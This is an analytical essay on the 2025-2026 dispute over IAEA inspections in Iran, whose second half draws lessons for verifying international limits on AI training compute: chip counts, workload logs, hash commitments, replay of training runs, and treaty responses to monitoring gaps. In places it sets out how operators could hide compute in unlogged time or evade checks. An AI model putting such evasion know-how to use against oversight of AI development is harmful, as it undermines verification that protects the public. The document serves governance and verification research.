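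In a legal argument published by Tabnak, Iran says the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Iran also disputes that the agreement can never be suspended, citing the records of Committee 22, which drafted the model agreement in 1970 and 1971.

By November Najafi was claiming a legal right to suspend Iran's obligations, though he said Iran had not used it. According to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, he told the Board that Iran would judge each inspection request separately and asked whether inspection data could help guide new strikes. He also complained that the Agency had not condemned the attacks as it had condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

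The fear that inspections serve the attackers has some basis. Israel attacked the day after the Board's June 2025 resolution, and the United States and Israel attacked the day after Grossi's report of 27 February 2026. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, pointed to the 2025 sequence and asked whether the Agency was again providing political cover. A campaign on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the resolution caused the attack, but it does make it harder for Iranian officials to trust the next resolution.

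### Checking the two cases against the record

The Western claim that nothing technical prevents inspections covers rubble and radiation but not missiles, and the Agency itself stopped inspections in June 2025 and February 2026 because of attacks. Western governments also seldom emphasize that the strikes, not an Iranian refusal, broke continuity of knowledge of the 60 percent stock.

Iran's claim of impossibility is harder to defend. Najafi's phrase "materially impossible" closely follows the rule on force majeure that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The rule excuses a state from an obligation when an outside force makes it impossible to meet, but not when the force only makes it harder or riskier to meet. Iran admitted inspectors to 12 undamaged facilities between August 2025 and February 2026 while the threat of attack remained, so it could evidently judge some visits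 safe.

The excuse is even weaker for paperwork. Iran could have reported how much uranium it had lost and in what form without saying where the rest was. It could also have shown inspectors the design documents for the new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran. In its note, published in Tabnak, Iran attributes the end of the Cairo arrangement for inspections to a "confrontational approach" by the European governments that ended in a hostile resolution, which explains its anger but not any inability to meet its obligations.

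Iran has a stronger argument when it says that a total ban on suspension goes beyond the agreement's text. The agreement stays in force while Iran is in the treaty, but that alone does not determine whether Iran may pause particular duties during an attack. Even so, a right to pause during an attack would hardly cover 17 months, because nuclear sites were not being bombed for most of that time.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, told state television that there was no basis for referral because the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews. His claim is partly right about access to the bombed sites, but it cannot be right about the June 2025 finding, which the Board adopted before the attacks.

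### Votes against, and abstentions

Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions that followed the strikes. In September 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, the Arms Control Association reports. In June they had warned that a political resolution could damage cooperation with the Agency and complicate diplomacy. They also reject the 2025 return of the older UN sanctions resolutions, which the Western governments cite.

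Their legal objection is weak if the June 2025 finding stands, because the Statute then requires a report. Their practical objection is stronger, because Iran ended the Cairo arrangement on the day of the November 2025 resolution, and the June 2026 resolution had led to no inspections of the damaged sites by November.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
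| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Seats on the Board change only after the Agency's General Conference each September, so the same 35 states were entitled to vote each time. Two of them apparently moved from abstaining to supporting the text between the votes. Waiting probably became harder to defend as the gap lengthened.

It is hard to know why some members kept abstaining, because the Board meets behind closed doors. A government might abstain because it doubts the law, dislikes the timing or does not want to take sides in a war. Iran has counted abstentions as opposition. Only three members voted against the November 2025 text, but Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures* reports Iran's foreign ministry as saying that about half had rejected it.

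### Deciding without knowing

A government can act on a possibility that it could never prove. Let $p$ be the chance that a state is secretly making a weapon, $p'$ the chance after some countermeasure, $L$ the harm if it succeeds and $C$ the cost of the countermeasure. Acting is worthwhile if

$$(p - p')\,L > C$$

Suppose a weapon would cause 100 units of harm, a military strike would cause 3, and the chance of a weapon is 10 percent. If the strike cuts that chance to 4 percent, it prevents 6 units of expected harm, more than it causes. If it ends inspections and persuades the state that it needs a bomb, the chance might rise to 12 percent, and the strike would make matters worse even if it caused no direct harm. Demanding an inspection has little downside, so even a small chance of diversion can justify it. Worst-case planning often goes wrong by considering only the probability of a weapon,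 $p$, and the harm it would cause, $L$, while ignoring how the response changes the probability, $p'$.

The strikes on Iran probably both lowered and raised the chance that it will build a nuclear weapon, because they wrecked nearly all its known centrifuges but also ended the monthly checks on its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to review its defence doctrine, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026).

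A state can gain from leaving matters unclear, but it can also lose heavily. By staying silent, Iran hides possible targets, keeps something to trade for sanctions relief, and may deter enemies who cannot exclude a hidden weapon. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and part of its chemical arsenal in 1991, without inspectors present, and kept poor records of the destruction. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments assumed that Iraq probably still had the weapons it could not account for. Search teams later found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein reportedly told his interrogators that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had such weapons, but the same doubt helped make the case for the invasion.

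The danger for Iran may have eased a little. The day after the Assembly's call, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no more need for military action, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. He also said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, "one way or the other", which falls short of the guarantee Iran wants.

Leaving the treaty would take three months' notice. After that the safeguards agreement would no longer be in force, so refusing inspectors would no longer breach it. The Agency would know no more about the uranium than before, and other governments would have even more reason to assume it was meant for weapons.

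## What the nuclear experience implies for logging AI computation

Some researchers want states to agree on limits for the training of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors checking such a limit could count the chips during a visit, but they would need records to know what the chips had been used for since the last one. The IAEA faces the same kind of problem in nuclear safeguards.

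No treaty of this kind exists, but regulators already set thresholds based on the amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states verified nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure in detecting violations, and each followed weaker systems. The paper concludes that verifying rules on large AI training runs could be about as hard as tasks that states have already managed, if they prepare. They would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to set up a limited system early, with powers that could expand.

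Iran's withdrawal of the voluntary monitoring at its centrifuge workshops suggests that monitoring powers should be binding. If an AI treaty made chip counts binding but left workload logs (records of which computations ran on which chips, and when) to a voluntary annex, a government could end the logging and still say it was honouring the treaty.

### Chips, transfers and workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to AI. Under its scheme, inspectors have to establish that declared workloads ran as declared and followed the rules. They also have to establish that known data centres did no other large-scale work and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. Logs help with all of these tasks except ruling out a hidden data centre.

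The four kinds of knowledge that survive a nuclear gap so unequally have rough counterparts in computing.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | What is left after a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in a store | Chips in a data centre | The chips, which inspectors can count again |
| Shipments in and out | Chips bought, moved or scrapped | The net change, plus the suppliers' records |
| How long a reactor ran | Workloads | Whatever somebody logged |
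| Enriched uranium produced | Weights of a trained model | Possibly many copies, in unknown places |

A recount of chips can reveal more than a recount of uranium, which gives only the net change, because each chip can carry its own identity number. Suppose inspectors list 10,000 chips, lose access for a year and find 10,000 when they return. If 2,000 of the identity numbers are new, the inspectors know that 2,000 of the original chips are gone, and which ones.

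The recount would miss chips that both arrived and left during the gap, but their manufacturer would have its own record of selling them. Iran's yellowcake had no such separate record. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. One estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H100 alone at 1.5 to 2 million.

Sampling keeps this manageable. Applied to a data centre that declares 200,000 chips, the IAEA's formula shows how many inspectors must look for to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 are missing:

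$$200{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.1^{1/10{,}000}\right) \approx 46$$

Recounting the chips cannot show what they computed. New data constantly overwrite a chip's working memory, which goes blank when the power is off. A chip used last month to train a prohibited model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Used reactor fuel at least stays radioactive, which leaves some evidence of its use. Electricity bills might show roughly how long the chips ran, but not what they were computing.

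### Turning chip-hours into operations

The number of operations a cluster performs is the product of the number of chips $N$, each chip's peak speed $R$, the fraction $u$ of that speed it achieves on real work, and the time $t$. For 10,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second (roughly an H100), running at 40 percent for 30 days:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

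This is just over the EU threshold. A cluster of 200,000 such chips reaches that threshold in about 35 hours and performs $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, fifty times the threshold, in about 72 days.

Inspectors can also run the calculation backwards, to test whether the declared work fills the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Its simplest form divides the declared operations by what one chip should achieve in an hour:

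$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{3{,}600 \times R \times u}$$

Suppose meters show that the 10,000 chips ran for all 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares workloads totalling $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If the chips can achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, the declared workloads would take 6.25 million chip-hours, leaving 13 percent of the total unexplained. If they can achieve 50 percent, the workloads would take only 5 million, leaving 31 percent unexplained. The number of operations the chips could have performed in the unexplained time rises from about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $4 \times 10^{24}$.

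The unexplained time resembles material unaccounted for, and utilisation is the least reliable number used to calculate it. Baker and colleagues write that utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on workload, hardware and software. They would have inspectors assume a high value, so that nobody gains hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. An honest operator with inefficient software would then fail the test, so they suggest that inspectors' engineers help such operators run more efficiently.

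The uncertainty also grows with the size of the cluster. In 30 days, 200,000 chips perform about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and a 5 percent error in that total is $10^{25}$ operations, which equals the EU threshold. Large plutonium plants have the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to workloads that use thousands of chips for several months.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed measurements of their own activity. These measurements would largely replace the guess about utilisation, which could narrow the error. Inspectors would then have to trust the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough for that.

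### Committing to a record while the work is under way

A log is much stronger evidence if the operator could not have written it afterwards. Operators can help show this with a hash, a short code that takes little computing to calculate from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. An operator who hands over a log's hash at noon has committed to its contents at that time without revealing them.

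*SciCheck* (2026) applies this to training runs that scientists submit for checking. The scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the state of the model at the start, the weights at the end, and a list of the data used in between. After each epoch (a complete pass through the training data), a Merkle tree combines the hashes of the saved files in pairs until one remains, and the scientist records this final hash on a shared ledger. With 1,024 files, ten further hashes would be enough to prove that any particular file was among them. A random draw picks the segments that a second scientist will re-run only after the final hash is recorded.

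Committing once per epoch would be too infrequent for the largest language models. They are often trained on most of their data only once, so an epoch can last as long as the run. A treaty would have to set the interval in hours. With hourly commitments, the uncommitted work of 200,000 chips would never exceed about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3 percent of the EU threshold.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose continuous commitments in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A device at the data centre's boundary would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the hashes to the inspecting side, while the operator would keep the underlying data. Inspectors could later choose any hash, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and let a separate facility repeat the computation. If enough of these checks succeed, little chip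 time remains for undeclared work. The device records traffic across the boundary but not the calculations inside, so the group is also working on taps for the links between chips.

In this design the inspectors hold the hashes and the operator holds everything else. This improves on the arrangement under which Iran kept the Agency's sealed recordings, because the inspectors would be able to detect any later change to a record. But they cannot reconstruct a file from its 32-byte hash if the operator has lost it, deleted it or refuses to hand it over.

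Keeping a copy of the records outside the operator's sole control would protect against loss and deletion. For example, the operator could encrypt the logs, deposit them in a third country and keep the key, so that the custodian could not read them. The operator could not destroy the deposited copy but could still withhold the key, so the treaty would have to specify who else holds part of the key.

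Baker and colleagues, however, suggest protecting customers' privacy by storing their data locally, perhaps for only a few days. *SciCheck* saves disk space by deleting every segment that the draw did not select. Both approaches are sensible for routine checks, but the deleted data could not be examined if a doubt arose a year later. Logs deleted after a week would be useless after a lapse as long as the one at Iran's bombed sites.

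### How well replay works

To check a segment, *SciCheck* restores the saved starting point, repeats the steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the weights the scientist committed to. It judges the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{distance between replayed and recorded end}}{\text{distance between start and recorded end}}$$

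The error is seldom exactly zero, even for an honest run, because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add in a different order on each run, so inspectors need to know how much honest runs differ before they can call a difference suspicious.

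Engineers can remove much of this variation. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a trained model's output exactly and conclude that known methods can eliminate all of them, for instance by fixing the random numbers and using whole-number arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already repeat their output bit for bit if the hardware, software and grouping of inputs stay the same. For training, Baker and colleagues cite limited experiments from 2023 in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

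Recent tests are encouraging but small. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay. They tested the method on training runs for language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and report minimal overhead for the developer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, about 200 times as many as the largest model they tested.

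Replay is much harder when a workload depends on the outside world. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports ten replays of recorded runs of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with other software. Every replay used the model's stored answers instead of calling the live model, but only two finished within the five-minute limit. The other eight were waiting for network connections and other outside systems. Replaying an agent's work would require a log of everything the agent received from elsewhere, as well as the model's output.

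Inspectors do not have to replay much. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and they check $k$ at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false record if only one in a thousand were false, regardless of the total number of records. The calculation assumes that every check of a false record exposes it, and whether that holds depends on the rounding problem above.

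The computation needed to check a very large training run depends on how often the operator saves the run's state. If 5 percent of the segments in the 72-day run on 200,000 chips are false, replaying 45 segments gives a 90 percent chance of finding a false one. With a state saved every hour, each replay takes 200,000 chip-hours, and 45 take 9 million, which would occupy 12,500 chips for a month. With a state saved every ten minutes, the 45 replays take 1.5 million chip-hours, or about 2,100 chips for a month. But 5 percent of the run's $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations is two and a half times the EU threshold. If 2 percent were false, which is $10^{25}$ operations, inspectors would need 114 replays for the same chance of finding a false segment.

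### Outages and shared failures

Loggers and chips will both sometimes stop for innocent reasons. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. From these figures Cankaya and colleagues estimate one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. Over 72 days that is nearly 7,000 failures. Inspectors would face the same problem as the IAEA does with accidentally broken seals.

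The logging equipment therefore needs its own status reports, as safeguards cameras do. How often it should report depends on the computation threshold a rule sets. If status messages arrive once a day, a logger on the 200,000-chip cluster could be down for almost 24 hours before anyone noticed, and the chips could perform about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations in that time. That is 70 percent of the EU threshold but little more than 1 percent of $5 \times 10^{26}$. A rule at the EU threshold would therefore need hourly messages, while daily messages would be enough for a rule at $5 \times 10^{26}$.

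Backup measures, such as a seal alongside a camera, help only if no single event can stop them all. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent, but the taps and the sensors would probably both rely on a computing cluster that each side trusts, so a fault in it would delay the analysis of data from both.

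The bigger shared weakness is their dependence on access. A government that expelled inspectors would stop them from reading the taps and sensors, and could end the interviews and visits at which staff might report a violation. Intelligence agencies would continue their work, and inspectors would still have any hashes and status reports that had already left the country, which is a strong reason to send those out continuously.

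### The longest tolerable gap

The AI equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the time a cluster would need for a prohibited run. The table uses the same chips and 40 percent utilisation as before. The middle threshold comes from California's law on frontier AI models.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to $10^{25}$ operations | Time to $10^{26}$ | Time to $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
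| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 200,000 | 35 hours | 14 days | 72 days |

An entire run could escape the log in gaps of these lengths, so a useful limit has to be well below them. A ten-day gap would matter little at the smallest cluster under any of the thresholds, but at the largest it would be long enough to exceed the EU threshold several times over. Chips twice as fast would halve every figure, much as Iran's rising production shortened the gap that inspectors could tolerate there.

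The limit on the length of a gap should also depend on what the operator already has. An operator with a declared model that took $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations would need only another $10^{26}$ to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$. That would take 200,000 chips 14 days, compared with 72 days from scratch. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium shortened the remaining work in the same way. Unlogged hours add up across gaps because training can resume from a saved state, so the treaty should limit their total over a year as well as the length of any one gap.

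### What should follow a gap

Iran and the IAEA had no agreed rule for what a lapse in JCPOA monitoring would mean. Grossi gave his estimate of three to four weeks when inspectors were already removing the cameras, and by then each side could treat the figure as a tactic in the dispute.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then sample the suspect facility more often, and then ask for more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate. The states enforcing the treaty could also impose partial penalties.

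A pause stops the gap from growing, but it is expensive. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere in their calculations, switching off 200,000 chips costs 9.6 million dollars a day. An operator would strongly resist a pause that nobody had agreed to beforehand.

The treaty would also have to specify how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that it could let inspectors presume that a refusal hides a violation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The dispute over Iran favours the second option, because inspectors can prove a refusal without guessing what it concealed. A treaty could go further and count unlogged chip-hours against the operator's limit as if they had all gone into one run. Operators would then have a strong reason to keep their loggers working, though the rule would need exceptions for genuine breakdowns.

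Chips might also respond automatically when monitoring lapses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a licence inside the chip that a regulator would renew periodically, and without which the chip would slow down or stop. A seal cannot do this to a centrifuge. Related proposals would let a large run start only after every party had signed for it. Nobody has built a prototype of this or settled what should happen when a party does not answer, and a government would be reluctant to let a rival halt its data centres by not answering.

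### Where the comparison with uranium fails

An enrichment plant cannot repeat last year's production for inspectors, but an AI operator that saved the data, code and intermediate states of a training run can repeat any part of it. A lapse in live monitoring may therefore be repairable. If a network tap fails for a week but inspectors still receive hashes of the saved states, replay can later confirm the training declared for that week. Without those hashes, the saved files are closer to a nuclear operator's own books after a gap in monitoring. Even a perfect replay confirms only the work that the operator declared, so inspectors still need the count of chip-hours to judge whether the chips could have done other work.

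Model weights are much harder to control than uranium. Taking 42 kg from a uranium store leaves it 42 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so weights have no material balance. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inventory taken after a gap in monitoring therefore could not show that nobody had trained a prohibited model. A later agreement also could not eliminate such a model as reliably as dilution would eliminate Iran's 60 percent uranium, because nobody could confirm that the last copy had been deleted.

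Prompt detection, while training is still under way, therefore matters more than it does for uranium, where even a late recount can show how much is left. Monitoring after training still has some value, because running a large model for millions of users takes many chips, and logs of that use could reveal it. A small group using the model for a few tasks would be much harder to notice.

The amount of computation that matters also changes over time, unlike the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU, which has stayed the same for decades. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and manufacturers make more and faster chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They think verification would mainly give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

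*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies a related problem with exempting small data centres. Inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips at such sites and then leave the sites alone, but progress in training one model across several sites makes it harder to say which are too small to matter.

### Secrecy and cost

An AI company's weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and its logs may contain customers' private messages. Recording hashes instead of the data itself protects some of this information. However, someone could still identify a very short message by hashing every likely message in advance and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could identify sequences of up to about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They recommend hashing longer passages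 or many messages together.

Replay is more sensitive because the weights and data themselves have to enter a facility outside the operator's sole control. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides guard the facility. The inspecting side would supply and secure the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves, ideally little more than a yes or no.

States may also object to revealing where their data centres are. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. That precedent has been less reassuring since June 2025, when foreign governments bombed Iranian facilities that the IAEA had been inspecting. Many states that host data centres lack the two superpowers' ability to deter an attack. Still, the largest data centres are hard to hide, so declaring their locations would add little to what an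 attacker could learn from satellite images.

Storage is a minor expense. Cankaya and colleagues consider a deliberately wasteful case in which 100,000 chips only answer customers and the operator keeps every message, with all its formatting, for a year. The messages fill 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes), and the hard drives cost about 22.5 million euros. At 30,000 dollars each, the chips alone would cost 3 billion dollars. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month costs about 0.01 percent as much as processing it.

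Training logs would be smaller still. If each saved state took 5 terabytes, a plausible size for a large model, hourly copies over 72 days would fill 8.6 petabytes of drives, which would cost about 155,000 euros. Saving every ten minutes would cost six times as much in storage but would cut the cost of computing 45 replays from about 18 million dollars to 3 million. Security, staff and the trusted replay facility would probably account for most of the total cost.

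### What exists so far

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection | Uses established inspection methods, but no AI treaty applies them |
| Security features in chips | On sale, with a mixed record against attackers |
| Replay of training segments | Working software, tested by Liu and Sharma on relatively small models |
| Hashing traffic at the boundary | Design by Cankaya and colleagues, who have not built the device |
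| Taps on links between chips | Proposed; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Starting a run only with every party's approval | No prototype |

The parts for the boundary device are already on sale, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. In their worst case, a 100,000-chip cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, some 8,000 times as much, but they note that commercial hardware already works at such speeds.

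The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has gone furthest in using the chip features. In a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, it used them to run safety tests on a model confidentially. This is useful practice for inspectors, but accounting for every hour of a data centre's work is a different task. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get round both the chip features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

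Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware, so states could start with them. Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people who could report a violation or be interviewed. Meta's paper on Llama 3, for example, lists 529 contributors. Both methods may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a data centre is being used for.
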